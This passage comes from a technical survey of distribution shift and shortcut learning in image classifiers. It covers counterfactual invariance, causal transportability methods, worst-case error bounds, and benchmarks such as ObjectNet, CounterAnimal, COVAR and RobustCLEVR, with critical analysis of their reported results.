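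*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves that no set of independence conditions limits how often the prediction would change under an intervention on *Z*, even when there are only two possible predictions. It also shows that, for discrete variables, almost none of the causal models that satisfy the conditions are counterfactually invariant (the exceptions form a set of measure zero).

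High accuracy does, however, limit how often a classifier's answers can change. The classifiers in the example misclassify half of the cows. The earlier bound is the sum of the two error rates, so a classifier with two labels that misclassifies only 2% of the cows on each ground can change at most 4% of its answers when the cows are moved, provided that the cows on the two grounds are otherwise alike. A robust classifier with a low error rate in every group is therefore fairly close to invariant, whether or not it was trained with an independence penalty. The bound is of little use for a pneumonia classifier with an AUC of 75%.

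Fawkes and Evans also show that, in almost all discrete causal models, an invariant function can use only variables that *Z* does not affect. If *Z* affects every input, the function must be constant, so the classifier gives the same answer for every image. This looks worrying for photographs, because a change of scanner or lighting can alter every pixel.

"Almost all" still allows exceptions. If a new scanner brightens every pixel by the same amount, the differences between pixels stay the same, and a classifier can safely use them. Such a regularity is rare among all conceivable causal models, but scanners and lamps do follow regular physical laws. The exception no longer holds once some pixels reach maximum brightness, because their differences then change too. It therefore seems more sensible to measure how close a classifier comes to invariance than to expect exact invariance.

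That measurement requires pairs of images. Kavak and colleagues made such pairs from simple drawn shapes, because software can generate their true counterfactuals. A network trained with their penalty hardly responded to changes in the two unwanted variables, while an ordinary network was highly sensitive to both. When the penalty covered only one of the variables, the network still responded somewhat to each. So the penalty can bring a network close to invariance in practice, although the independence condition doesn't guarantee it. For real scans, the second image must be generated. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) report that their generated X-rays can reveal when a classifier relies on a shortcut.

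### Shifts in data source

The unwanted variable can also be the source of the data. Suppose 40% of the scans from a specialist hospital show pneumonia, compared with 10% from a general hospital. A network that recognizes the specialist hospital's scanner can use it to predict the disease. If that hospital later starts screening all its patients, a much smaller share of its scans will show pneumonia, and the network will give too many false alarms.

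Adding a second hospital to the training data can therefore make a model worse. Compton and Zhang (2023), in *When More is Less*, tried combinations of four public chest X-ray datasets and nine labels. In 43% of the settings, a model trained on two hospitals had lower worst-group accuracy across both than a model trained on only one of them. They attribute this to hospital-specific traces in the images, which become a shortcut when the hospitals differ in how common the disease is. Balancing the data helped only in some cases.

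In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) call such a change provenance shift. They define it as a change in P(*Y* | *Z*) between training and use, where the source *Z* affects both the data *X* and the label *Y*, and the causal graph stays the same. They show that a classifier that is counterfactually invariant to the source has the same average loss after any such shift, as long as the overall frequency of each label stays the same. To approach this invariance in practice, they recommend the conditional criterion *f*(*X*) ⊥ *Z* | *Y*.

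When the image causes the label, their proof also assumes that changing the source would not change the label. This assumption fits poorly with a graph in which the source affects the label. For hospitals, selection may be the better description, because moving a patient's scan to another hospital doesn't change whether the patient has pneumonia. Tan and colleagues note that if a hidden common cause links source and label in the causal case, the unconditional criterion is the right one.

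They compared 17 methods with ERM, but only on text. In training, the label was about four times as common in one source as in the other, and in the shifted test this ratio was reversed. ERM had an average worst-group accuracy of 57% on three datasets. Discarding examples until source and label were unrelated raised it to 65%, and repeating examples from the rarer combinations raised it to 64%. IRM reached 59% and an MMD penalty 58%. Both balancing methods remove the association from the training data, as the weights of Makar and colleagues do. On these datasets, they worked better than training the network to ignore an association still present in the data.

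## Estimating the causal effect of the image on the label

The right independence penalty depends on whether the label causes the image or the image causes the label. In *Causal Transportability for Visual Recognition*, Mao, Xia and colleagues (2022) treat the image as the cause, as when a person looks at an image and then writes down "waterbird". They propose that a classifier should estimate this causal effect instead of the association between images and labels. Their method needs only one set of labelled images, without records of the backgrounds or a division into environments.

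### An annotator in the causal model

Their SCM has two observed variables, the image *X* and the label *Y*:

- image: *X* = *f_X*(*U_X*, *U_XY*)
- label: *Y* = *f_Y*(*X*, *U_XY*)

The hidden variable *U_XY*, called the concept vector, stands for whatever produces both the object's core features and its label, such as the concepts "flippers" and "wing". *U_X* covers nuisances such as the background. The function *f_Y* represents the annotator, who looks at the picture and also has an idea of what a waterbird is.

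The training and test pictures come from different domains. Mao and colleagues assume that the annotators and the mix of concepts are the same in both, but that concepts and backgrounds may combine differently to form pictures. A node *S* in the causal graph, with an arrow to *X*, represents this difference. *S* = 0 selects the training version of *f_X*, which mostly puts waterbirds on water, and *S* = 1 selects the test version, which often puts them on land. A mechanism without an arrow from *S* must be the same in both domains. A quantity is transportable if the graph and the data from one domain are enough to compute it for the other.

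If annotators knew nothing about an object except what the picture showed, there would be no arrow from *U_XY* to the label. A given picture would then get the same labels in both domains, and P(*Y* | *X*) would stay the same. The association can change only if information about the object also reaches the label by another route. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes a realistic case in which a radiologist's report depends on the scan, but perhaps also on blood tests.

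### What carries over to a new domain

Mao and colleagues prove that the association P(*Y* | *X*) does not carry over to the new domain and that the causal effect P(*Y* | do(*X*)) does. Here do(*X* = *x*) means showing the annotator picture *x* regardless of what stood in front of the camera. Writing both quantities as sums over the possible concepts *u* shows the reason:

P(*y* | *x*) = Σ_u P(*u* | *x*) P(*y* | *x*, *u*)

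P(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ_u P(*u*) P(*y* | *x*, *u*)

The annotator's behaviour, P(*y* | *x*, *u*), is the same in both domains, and so is P(*u*). But P(*u* | *x*), the probability of a concept given the picture, depends on how concepts and backgrounds combine. (Strictly, the graph implies only that the association can change, not that it must.)

Suppose a camera trap's night pictures show only the ground, and a ranger labels them from the animals' tracks. P(cow | grass) is 0.9 if cows and camels are distributed as in the earlier example, and 0.2 in a country where 20% of cows and 80% of camels stand on grass. Swapping the picture doesn't change the tracks, so P(cow | do(grass)) is 0.5 in both countries, and this stable causal effect doesn't help tell cows from camels.

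Mao and colleagues also prove that P(*Y* | do(*X*)) is not identifiable from images and labels alone. For example, in a dataset where half of the pictures show a cow and the label always matches the picture, the same data could have come from two different labeling processes. If annotators read the labels off the pictures, showing them a picture of a cow makes the label "cow" with probability 1. If the farmer who led each animal to the camera wrote the labels without looking at the pictures, swapping the picture has no effect and the probability stays at 0.5.

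### Three assumptions and a formula

To get an answer anyway, Mao and colleagues add three assumptions:

1. A picture consists of low-level signals *W*, such as patches of blue or the texture of feathers, and interpretable factors *Z*, such as "waterbird shape". The annotator uses *Z*, which is a function of *W*. Hidden concepts may link *W* to the label, but they can affect *Z* only through *W*.
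2. A neural network turns the picture into a list of numbers *R*, its representation, without losing information about *Z*. Pictures with different *Z* never get the same *R*.
3. Another network receives *R* from picture *x* together with a different picture *x′*. It predicts the label as the true annotator would, given *Z* from *x* and *W* from *x′*.

The proof then rewrites the causal effect step by step, with P̂ for probabilities that the networks supply:

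- P(*y* | do(*x*)) = P(*y* | do(*z*, *w*)), because the picture consists of these two parts.
- This equals P(*y* | do(*z*)), because once *z* is fixed, setting *w* has no further effect on the label.
- This equals Σ_w′ P(*y* | *z*, *w′*) P(*w′*). Every non-causal path between *Z* and the label runs through *W*, so one can hold *W* fixed and then average over its values. This step is known as backdoor adjustment.
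- This equals Σ_x′ P̂(*y* | *r*, *x′*) P(*x′*), because the representation *r* supplies *z* and the other picture supplies *w′*.

Since the representation may be partly random, the last step averages over it as well:

P(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ_r P̂(*r* | *x*) Σ_x′ P̂(*y* | *r*, *x′*) P(*x′*).

In practice, this means combining the representation of one picture with the low-level content of many others and averaging the predictions.

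Mao and colleagues concede that the first assumption is strong and may not always hold. The backdoor step also requires every *z* to occur at least occasionally with every *w′*. This is impossible if *W* fully determines *Z*, because the pixels of a sparrow never occur with the shape of a gull. The network still outputs a number for such a pair, but the training images can't be used to check it.

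The third assumption is mostly a hope about what the network will learn. To encourage it, Mao and colleagues keep the network small and pass the other picture through it as a bag of small patches, which destroys the overall shape but keeps colour and texture. They expect the network to use *R* for shape, because once the patches supply the colour, taking it from *R* as well would not lower the training loss. But nothing prevents the network from taking colour from *R* too.

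### Averaging over other pictures

For handwritten digits, the representation comes from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct pictures. For photographs, it comes from networks that other researchers had already trained. The program trains the small network on the representation of one picture and patches from another picture of the same category, although elsewhere the paper describes taking both from the same picture. To classify a new picture, the program draws the representation ten times, combines each draw with patches from 256 training pictures of any category, and averages the 2,560 predictions.

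Suppose the network is given a picture of a gull in a forest. It gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.4 with forest patches and 0.9 with water patches. Using only the picture's own forest patches would lead to the wrong answer, but averaging over equal numbers of forest and water pictures gives 0.65, which is enough for the right one.

In the digit experiment, software gives the ten digits different background colours, and the test set pairs digits with colours in a new way. The Waterbirds scores under shift are for the worst group. RSC (representation self-challenging) trains a network by penalizing the features it relies on most.

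| Method | Digits, familiar colours | Digits, shifted colours | Waterbirds, no shift | Waterbirds, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 99.5% | 8.3% | 97.3% | 52.0% |
| RSC | 96.6% | 20.6% | 95.6% | 49.7% |
| IRM | 87.3% | 18.5% | not reported | not reported |
| Group DRO | not reported | not reported | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Patch network, one sample | 97.4% | 38.8% | 96.8% | 71.6% |
| Patch network, averaged | 82.9% | 51.4% | 96.8% | 77.9% |

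The second-to-last row is an ablation, a version of the method with one part removed. It uses the same trained network but makes a single prediction instead of averaging. It achieves 30.5 of the 43.1 points gained on the digits and 19.6 of the 25.9 points gained on Waterbirds. So more than two thirds of the improvement comes from the network's design and training, and the rest comes from the averaging in the formula. On the digits, averaging adds 12.6 points under shift but loses 14.5 points on familiar colours, so it helps overall only if more than about 54% of the pictures come from the shifted distribution.

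The comparison with group DRO is less impressive than it looks. Mao and colleagues call group DRO state of the art and beat it by a percentage point without using group labels. But the 76.9% they compare against is the result Sagawa and colleagues got with standard settings, before further changes raised it to 90.5%. The ERM baseline of 52.0% is also low, as other laboratories have reported up to about 75%.

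Mao and colleagues also tested the method on two collections that differ from ImageNet in style, ImageNet-Rendition (which includes art and cartoons) and ImageNet-Sketch. The method beat ERM by only 0.4 to 2.1 points when the representation came from contrastive networks, which learn without labels to represent altered versions of a picture alike, and by 5.3 to 8.5 points when it came from networks trained on labelled pictures. With the latter networks, however, RSC achieved much of the same gain and did better than the averaged network in two of the six comparisons. Averaging mattered more here than on Waterbirds. With contrastive representations, the version without averaging did worse than ERM on both collections.

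Neither collection has separate validation and test images, so Mao and colleagues report the best accuracy each method reached on the images used for evaluation. This inflates the scores by an unknown amount, so differences of about a point are weak evidence. On ImageNet-9 with adversarially chosen backgrounds, the gains with contrastive representations were 0.4 to 3.4 points.

### Do images cause labels?

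Researchers disagree about whether the image causes the label. Schölkopf and colleagues treat handwriting recognition as anticausal because the writer's intention precedes the image. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, hold that most machine learning tasks are anticausal. Arjovsky and colleagues take the opposite view of supervised learning in the dialogue that closes their paper. They argue that annotators produce the label after seeing the image, so P(*Y* | *X*) should be stable across environments.

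*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* proposes a third view, in which hidden "nature variables" cause both the image and the label. *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2020) gives a medical example in which a pathogen, revealed by a laboratory test, determines the diagnosis and causes what the scan shows.

One argument for the anticausal view comes from semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled images to a small labelled set. If images cause labels, and the process that generates images is independent of the one that labels them, the distribution of images contains no information about how annotators label them, so unlabelled images should be of little use. If labels cause images, unlabelled images may help, and *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* reports that they usually do. But this evidence can't settle the causal direction, because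 Castro and colleagues point out that unlabelled data can also stabilize training when the image is the cause, and that well-tuned training on labelled data alone often does as well.

*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* also argues against the causal view on the grounds that trained classifiers fail in new domains and are easy to fool. These failures show that the networks have not learned the annotators' rule well enough to apply it to unfamiliar pictures. They don't show that annotators would label the same picture differently in another domain.

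Castro and colleagues offer a more useful test, which is to ask whether the label would have been different if someone had edited the image beforehand. Suppose a dermatologist looks at a picture of a mole and labels it benign, suspicious or malignant. Editing the picture could change that label, so the image causes it. The result of a biopsy of the same mole would not change, and is better seen as a proxy for the disease that causes the mole's appearance. The causal direction therefore depends on where the label came from, and the same picture can have labels of both kinds. The direction can also vary between things in one picture. Lopez-Paz (2016) notes in *From Dependence to Causation* that a road helps cause the presence of a car, while the car causes its shadow.

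The method of Mao and colleagues depends on whether the image affects the label. If editing the image can't change the label, P(*Y* | do(*X*)) equals P(*Y*). For example, editing a photo of a mole doesn't change whether the mole is malignant, so if 30% of biopsied moles are malignant, a perfect estimate of the causal effect would assign every one of them a 30% risk. The same is true if image and label have a common cause but neither affects the other. The causal effect is a sensible target only when people assign the labels by looking at the images, as annotators did for ImageNet.

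Waterbirds and the coloured digits fail the test, since their labels existed before software made the pictures. The causal effect of these pictures on their labels is literally zero, and a classifier that estimated it correctly would be guessing. The model could still apply if the label were defined as what an annotator would say about the finished picture. But an annotator can usually see the gull in the forest, so P(waterbird | picture) would be close to 1 in both domains and would transfer after all. ERM probably fails on such pictures because it has seen too few of them to learn this, not because the association has changed. The scores show that combining a representation with patches is useful, but they give little support to the causal explanation.

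### Bounds and generated pictures

Even without the three assumptions, the data limit how large the causal effect can be. Mao, Cha and colleagues, in *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning*, an earlier paper from 2021, start from a bound due to Pearl:

P(*x*, *y*) ≤ P(*y* | do(*x*)) ≤ P(*x*, *y*) + 1 − P(*x*).

In the cases where *x* occurred without intervention, the label is known. In the remaining share, 1 − P(*x*), forcing *x* could have led to either label. In the cow example, half of the pictures show grass and 45% show a cow on grass, so P(cow | do(grass)) lies between 0.45 and 0.95. When *x* is a single photograph, P(*x*) is nearly zero, so the bounds are nearly 0 and 1.

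The 2021 method is meant to narrow this range with generated pictures. It uses BigGAN, the image generator that Sauer and Geiger also started from, and shifts its internal values along 60 directions that change features such as viewpoint, size or background. The program chooses the shifts at random and independently of the class, so these features no longer predict the label. Mao, Cha and their co-authors prove that the width of the range becomes 1 − P(*x* | *z*), where *z* is the chosen way of shifting. Choosing shifts that make real pictures more probable under the generator therefore narrows the range.

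In the experiment, the estimated log P(*x* | *z*) rose from −5.30 without shifts to −5.11 with strong ones. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that the range for the causal effect covers more than 99% of the interval from 0 to 1 in both cases. The ImageNet accuracy of a network trained only on generated pictures also rose, from 17% to 40%, but the greater variety of the pictures seems a better explanation for this gain than the narrower range.

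Adding the shifted pictures to real ones had a smaller effect. A ResNet-152 trained only on ImageNet was 30.0% accurate on ObjectNet, a set of photographs with varied backgrounds and viewpoints. Adding ordinary BigGAN pictures raised accuracy to 33.2%, and the full method, which also transfers the style of the shifted pictures to real photographs, raised it to 34.7%. The ImageNet-only network trained for 40 fewer epochs (passes through the data), so the 1.5-point difference between the other two networks is a fairer measure of what the interventions add. On the ten-class coloured digits, the method was 29.6% accurate under shift.

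### Worst-case error from a causal graph

Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, instead bound the classifier's error in the new domain. The user supplies data from one or more source domains, a causal graph, and a list of the mechanisms that may differ in the target domain. Usually many target domains are compatible with this information, so the error has no single value. But one can look for the highest error in any of them:

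max P\*(*h*(*X*) ≠ *Y*), over all causal models that fit the source data and the graph,

where *h* is the classifier and P\* the distribution in the target domain. Jalaldoust and colleagues search for this maximum with SCMs made of neural networks, one for each domain. Mechanisms that the user has declared unchanged share the same network. The program fits the source models to the data and adjusts the remaining mechanisms of the target model to make the error as large as possible. With unlimited data, the result is the exact worst case.

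They tried this on the two-label coloured digits from the IRM experiments. In their graph, the grey digit causes the label, the label causes the colour, and digit and colour together produce the picture. The picture thus contains both a cause and an effect of the label. Only the choice of colour may change in the target domain, so

P\*(*x*, *y*) = P(*y*) Σ_c P\*(*c* | *y*) P(*x* | *c*, *y*),

where *x* is the coloured picture and *c* its colour. The source data supply P(*y*) and P(*x* | *c*, *y*), and only P\*(*c* | *y*) is unknown. The classifier's error is an average over the colours, so it is highest when each label always comes with the colour on which the classifier does worse. A rule based only on colour can then be wrong every time, while a rule based only on shape is still wrong only 25% of the time.

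| Classifier | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
| ERM | about 95% |
| Group DRO on the source domains | about 90% |
| IRM | about 65% |
| Random guessing | 50% |
| Trained on grey digits | 25% |
| Causal Robust Optimization | about 25% |

For this graph, anyone who has recorded the colours can compute the bound without neural causal models by measuring the error for each of the four combinations of label and colour and taking the higher error for each label. The more general method is needed when hidden causes or several changed mechanisms rule out this calculation.

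IRM does much worse here than in its original experiment, where it was 66.9% accurate with 90% of the colours reversed. Jalaldoust and colleagues say such gaps arise because they look for the worst domain for each classifier, while a benchmark uses one fixed test domain. That can't be the whole reason, because a classifier that is wrong on 65% of the pictures with reversed colours can be at most 41.5% accurate when 90% are reversed (0.9 × 35% + 0.1 × 100%). Their IRM network must have relied on colour more than the original one did.

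Causal Robust Optimization (CRO), the training method Jalaldoust and colleagues propose, searches for domains where a classifier does badly and trains on pictures generated from them. The first search uses a random classifier. In the digit experiment, it found a domain where nearly all the green pictures had the same label. A classifier trained on pictures from that domain used colour, so the next search found a domain with the colours reversed. Group DRO on both sets of pictures then produced a classifier that ignored colour and had a worst-case error of about 25%, the best possible. Jalaldoust and colleagues note that the comparison with the other methods isn't direct, because only CRO received the causal graph.

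They also show that the classifier that does best in the worst case need not use the causes of the label. In an invented example, the label depends on whether an odd number of ten switches are on, but is flipped 20% of the time. Another variable copies the label 90% of the time. The switches are on more often in some domains than in others, but the copying works the same way everywhere. A classifier that uses the switches, the label's direct causes, is wrong 20% of the time in every domain. One that uses the copy is wrong 3% to 5% of the time in the three domains they tried, and CRO finds this rule by itself. Arjovsky and colleagues recommended the direct causes because they allowed interventions on every variable except the label. Like the copy, a cow's horns are an effect of the label, its species, but they remain good evidence of it wherever cows grow the same horns.

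These guarantees require a complete graph and a correct list of what may change. Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge that this restricts the method to a narrow class of problems, and that images are hard to reason about causally. For the digits, the context was a single variable with two values, but for camera traps someone would have to list vegetation, light, camera type and everything else that might differ at a new site. The bound would not cover anything missing from that list.

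## Staged, selected and rendered scenes

Assigning backgrounds at random balances the camera, the kind of object and everything else that doesn't depend on the background, so the experimenter doesn't have to list these factors. But random assignment requires new pictures, either staged with real objects or rendered by a computer. Sorting existing photographs by background takes less work, but it involves no intervention.

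### Household objects in assigned rooms

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid Mechanical Turk workers to photograph objects in their own homes. Each worker chose one of ten kinds of object. A phone app then named a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations, all drawn at random. An animated box on the screen showed how to turn the object, and the worker lined the object up with it before taking the picture. The app showed almost no example objects, so that workers wouldn't pick ones that looked like the examples. The 5,982 workers took 95,824 pictures, and Barbu and colleagues kept 50,000 of them, covering 313 kinds of object. Many of the rejected pictures were photographs of screens, taken by workers who didn't have the object.

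On the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, six ImageNet-trained networks published between 2012 and 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. One of them, a ResNet-152, was 29% accurate on ObjectNet. Refitting its last layer on 16 ObjectNet pictures per class raised this to 45%, and using 64 per class raised it to 50%. In a pilot study, seven people were about 95% accurate. Mao and colleagues later used generated training pictures to raise a ResNet-152's accuracy by less than five points.

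The rooms were assigned at random, but the drop from ImageNet to ObjectNet also reflects every other difference between the two collections. For example, ObjectNet pictures often contain several objects, while ImageNet pictures often show a single object close up. Borji (2020), in *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet*, drew a box around the named object in all 18,574 pictures from the shared classes and gave six networks only the contents of the box. The networks scored 20 to 30 points higher than on whole pictures. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%. The gain over the published scores was about 10 to 15 points, because Borji's scores on whole pictures were lower than the published ones. Even if cropping added 30 points to the best published results, a gap of at least 15 points to ImageNet would remain.

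Comparing rooms within ObjectNet avoids this problem. Barbu and colleagues report a gap of 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 15 between camera angles and 20 between rotations. But they ranked the rooms separately for each class before averaging over classes, which exaggerates the gap. Each shared class has about 41 pictures per room on average. At an accuracy near 29%, chance alone would produce a gap of more than ten points between a class's best and worst rooms, so most of the 15 points could be noise. Ranking the rooms on half of the pictures and measuring the gap on the other half would have avoided this exaggeration.

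Some associations also remain despite the random assignment. Workers held some objects more often than others, and some kinds of object tend to have a particular colour. The design doesn't require photographs of the same object in two rooms, so it can measure average effects but would not detect the patchwork classifier from the cow example.

### Wildlife photographs sorted by background

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argued that tests built around ImageNet's shortcuts make CLIP look more robust than it is, since CLIP was trained on a much larger collection of web images and captions. To look for CLIP's own shortcuts, they built CounterAnimal from photographs on iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings. They removed unclear photographs by hand and labelled the background of each remaining one as snow,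 grass, water, sky or one of ten other types.

Wang and colleagues then ran a CLIP model on the photographs. The model classified each photograph by choosing which of the 1,000 ImageNet class names best completed its caption, "A photo of …". They kept the animals for which accuracy differed by more than five points between backgrounds. For each animal, they put the photographs with the highest-accuracy background in the "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in the "hard" group. This left 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. For example, the model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures in the sky but 41.8% in trees.

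The table shows some results for this model and others. In ViT network names, B, L and bigG indicate increasing size, and the number is the width in pixels of the patches into which the network divides each image.

| Network | Training data | Easy group | Hard group | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, used to choose the groups | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's own | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
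| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 79.8% | 64.4% | 15.5 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Wang and colleagues found smaller accuracy drops for larger CLIP models and for those trained on carefully filtered data, such as DataComp-1B, but more data alone did not reliably help. They also tested two models that combine CLIP's image network with a language model, giving them only 20 possible answers. MiniGPT4's accuracy dropped from 48.0% to 39.7% and LLaVA's from 40.1% to 30.1%.

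They conclude that ImageNet-trained networks are more robust to these shortcuts than CLIP. The difference is large between networks of the same design, such as the ViT-B/32 trained on ImageNet and the one trained on OpenAI's data, but it nearly disappears between networks with similar accuracy on the easy group. For example, the CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B loses 16.0 points and the ResNet-50 loses 15.4.

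The choice of photographs also puts CLIP at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues chose the backgrounds on which one CLIP model did worst, so the set reflects that model's particular weaknesses and some of its chance errors. Backgrounds chosen with an ImageNet network might have reversed the ranking. They did this to find CLIP's shortcuts, and they left out the most affected models when they studied the effect of size. But a test built this way can't show which kind of training is more robust in general. *From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP resists misleading visual features better than simple linear classifiers do, but is worse at handling ambiguous class names such as "crane" and writing in the picture.

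There is better evidence that CLIP's training method offers no special protection against relying on backgrounds. Wang and colleagues made a dataset with nine kinds of object, each with its own background colour in 80% of the training pictures. They fine-tuned CLIP on it with its own objective, which matches pictures to captions, and compared this with ordinary training on labels. Training with CLIP's objective made the model no more robust to changes in the colours, even when the captions named the background colour. They also proved that, in a simplified linear model, CLIP learns to use the background when it is a strong signal and nearly always matches the caption.

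### Why sorting doesn't isolate the background

Sorting images by background *B* compares P(correct | *B* = sky) with P(correct | *B* = tree). The result differs from an intervention on *B* if the background is correlated with something else that affects accuracy. For example, a vulture in the sky is usually flying with its wings spread, while one in a tree is perched and perhaps half hidden by leaves.

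Suppose a classifier ignores the background and recognizes 90% of flying vultures and 40% of perched ones. If 95% of the vultures in the sky photographs are flying and 95% of those in the tree photographs are perched, its accuracy is 87.5% in the sky and 42.5% in trees. These figures are almost exactly what Wang and colleagues measured, even though the background has no effect on this classifier. Distance, season and image quality can also differ between backgrounds.

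*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) offers some evidence that such differences matter. Its method, OCCAM, masks out an object's surroundings before classification. For two strong CLIP models, the gaps between the easy and hard groups were about 10 and 6 points both with and without OCCAM, so dependence on the background can't fully explain them.

In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) tried to identify which part of a picture caused each CLIP error. Their program groups similar patches of the picture, hides one group at a time and records how much this weakens the match with the class CLIP chose. If hiding background patches weakens the match most, the error counts as background-driven.

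CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Only 6.2% of the errors in the easy group and 7.3% of those in the hard group were background-driven, or 2.0% and 3.4% of all photographs in the respective groups. Background-driven errors therefore account for 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate between the groups. Most errors were confusions between similar classes, such as a jaguar labelled "cheetah".

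This method probably underestimates the effect of the background. Suppose CLIP labels a polar bear on grass "brown bear". The program attributes the error to the foreground because the evidence for "brown bear" comes from the animal. But on snow, the same bear might have had enough support for "polar bear" to be classified correctly. The program measures only the support for the wrong answer, so it misses any support for the right answer that was lost by replacing snow with grass. Detecting that loss would require a second picture of the same bear on snow.

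### One change at a time

Agarwal and colleagues made such pictures for a dataset called COVAR, short for "controlled variants". They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes and had an image-editing model place every object in 20 settings, from beaches to kitchens. They then made 11 further versions of each of the resulting 33,000 pictures by changing the object's size, viewpoint, orientation or position, or by cropping the picture, for a total of 396,000 pictures.

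The new backgrounds lowered the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 by 23.8 points on average, with losses ranging from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. These losses are measured against accuracy on unedited photographs, so they include the effect of any damage the editing model did to the objects.

Comparisons between edited versions are safer because every version starts from the same 33,000 pictures. The table shows accuracy, with the background-driven share of errors in parentheses.

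| CLIP model | New background | New background and viewpoint | New background and object size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 52.2% (15.6%) | 26.1% (16.8%) | 25.0% (33.9%) |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp-1B | 55.8% (23.6%) | 28.5% (22.9%) | 24.2% (50.7%) |
| ViT-H/14 at 378 pixels, DFN-5B | 65.2% (15.9%) | 36.7% (16.8%) | 39.3% (30.4%) |

Changes of viewpoint and size reduced accuracy by similar amounts, but only changes of size made background-driven errors much more common. This makes sense for smaller objects, because they show less detail and leave more room for background. Errors also became more frequent overall, so background-driven errors rose from about 7% to 25% of all pictures for the OpenAI model. The largest models were more accurate, but around 30% of their errors were still background-driven when the object's size changed. Horizontal flips and small shifts in position had little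 effect.

Background and object size therefore interact. A test that varies only the background and always keeps the object large and central could make a classifier look more robust than it would be on photographs of distant animals.

### Scenes rendered from a causal model

An image editor can change more than the instruction asked for. A graphics program changes only what follows from its settings, and whoever wrote the program knows the SCM. Drenkow and Unberath (2023), in *RobustCLEVR*, used the 3D program Blender to render scenes of simple geometric objects and degrade them with blur, clouds, lens distortion and other effects. The severity of each effect is

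γᵢ = fᵢ(γ_pa(i), εᵢ),

where γ_pa(i) stands for the severities of the effects that directly influence effect *i*, and εᵢ is a noise term. The program can render the same scene with and without an effect, so it produces exact counterfactual pairs.

Drenkow and Unberath tested six networks that divide a scene into objects rather than classify it. They measured performance as the average overlap between the regions the networks found and the true ones. The effects occur independently in one version of the structural causal model (SCM). Another version links them in a chain, so that each effect depends on the one before and the damage accumulates.

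The choice of SCM changed which network, SPAIR or GNM, looked more robust. When noise was the only effect, SPAIR had an overlap of 72% and GNM had 58%. When noise came last in a chain of seven effects, SPAIR had 37% and GNM had 45%. Much of SPAIR's loss probably came from an earlier step in the chain, a change in brightness called gamma. On its own, that change reduced SPAIR's overlap from 73% to 25% and GNM's from 61% to 46%.

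In another experiment, rare degraded images in the training data appeared to make most of the networks less robust. This result is hard to interpret because overlap on clean scenes also changed, from 65% to 29% for one network and from 12% to 73% for another. Each network was trained only once per condition, so unstable training could explain much of the difference.

Drenkow and Unberath don't claim that their SCMs match real cameras. They also kept the effects independent of the objects in the scene, so their tests don't include correlations like the one between cows and grass.

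### Estimating the effect of each camera setting

With real photographs, nobody can go back and change the exposure. Drenkow, Paul and colleagues, in *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness*, a 2026 conference paper, estimate what would have happened if every picture had been taken with a different setting. The auditor first draws a causal graph. In the main example, lighting, exposure time, aperture and ISO (the sensor's sensitivity) affect the image and can affect one another. The image determines both the label and the network's prediction, which together determine the performance measure *M*. If *M* is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, the average causal effect of changing factor *V* from *v* to *v′* is the resulting change in accuracy:

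ACE(*v* → *v′*) = E[*M* | do(*V* = *v′*)] − E[*M* | do(*V* = *v*)].

The graph shows which other factors, *W*, the auditor must adjust for. A statistical model μ(*w*, *v*), here a random forest, then learns to predict from the recorded settings whether the network will be right. The estimate is the average change in this prediction when *V* changes and *W* stays as recorded:

(1/*n*) Σ [μ(*wᵢ*, *v′*) − μ(*wᵢ*, *v*)].

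For example, suppose half of the photographs are dark. A classifier is right on 90% of bright photographs at low ISO and 85% at high ISO, and on 60% of dark photographs at low ISO and 55% at high ISO. High ISO lowers accuracy by five percentage points in either light. But photographers raise the ISO when it is dark, so suppose 80% of dark photographs have high ISO and 80% of bright ones have low ISO. Accuracy is then 84% over all low-ISO photographs and 61% over all high-ISO ones, a difference of 23 points. Adjusting for the light gives the correct difference of five.

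Drenkow and colleagues tested the method on data for which they knew the true effects. They drew ten random graphs, each with five kinds of image damage, and applied the damage to 50,000 ImageNet pictures. They found the true effects by generating the pictures again with one kind of damage fixed at a chosen level. The method's estimates for three networks were off by 0.8 to 0.9 points on average. The true effects averaged about five points, so the estimates are accurate enough to find the most harmful factors but not to rank those with similar effects.

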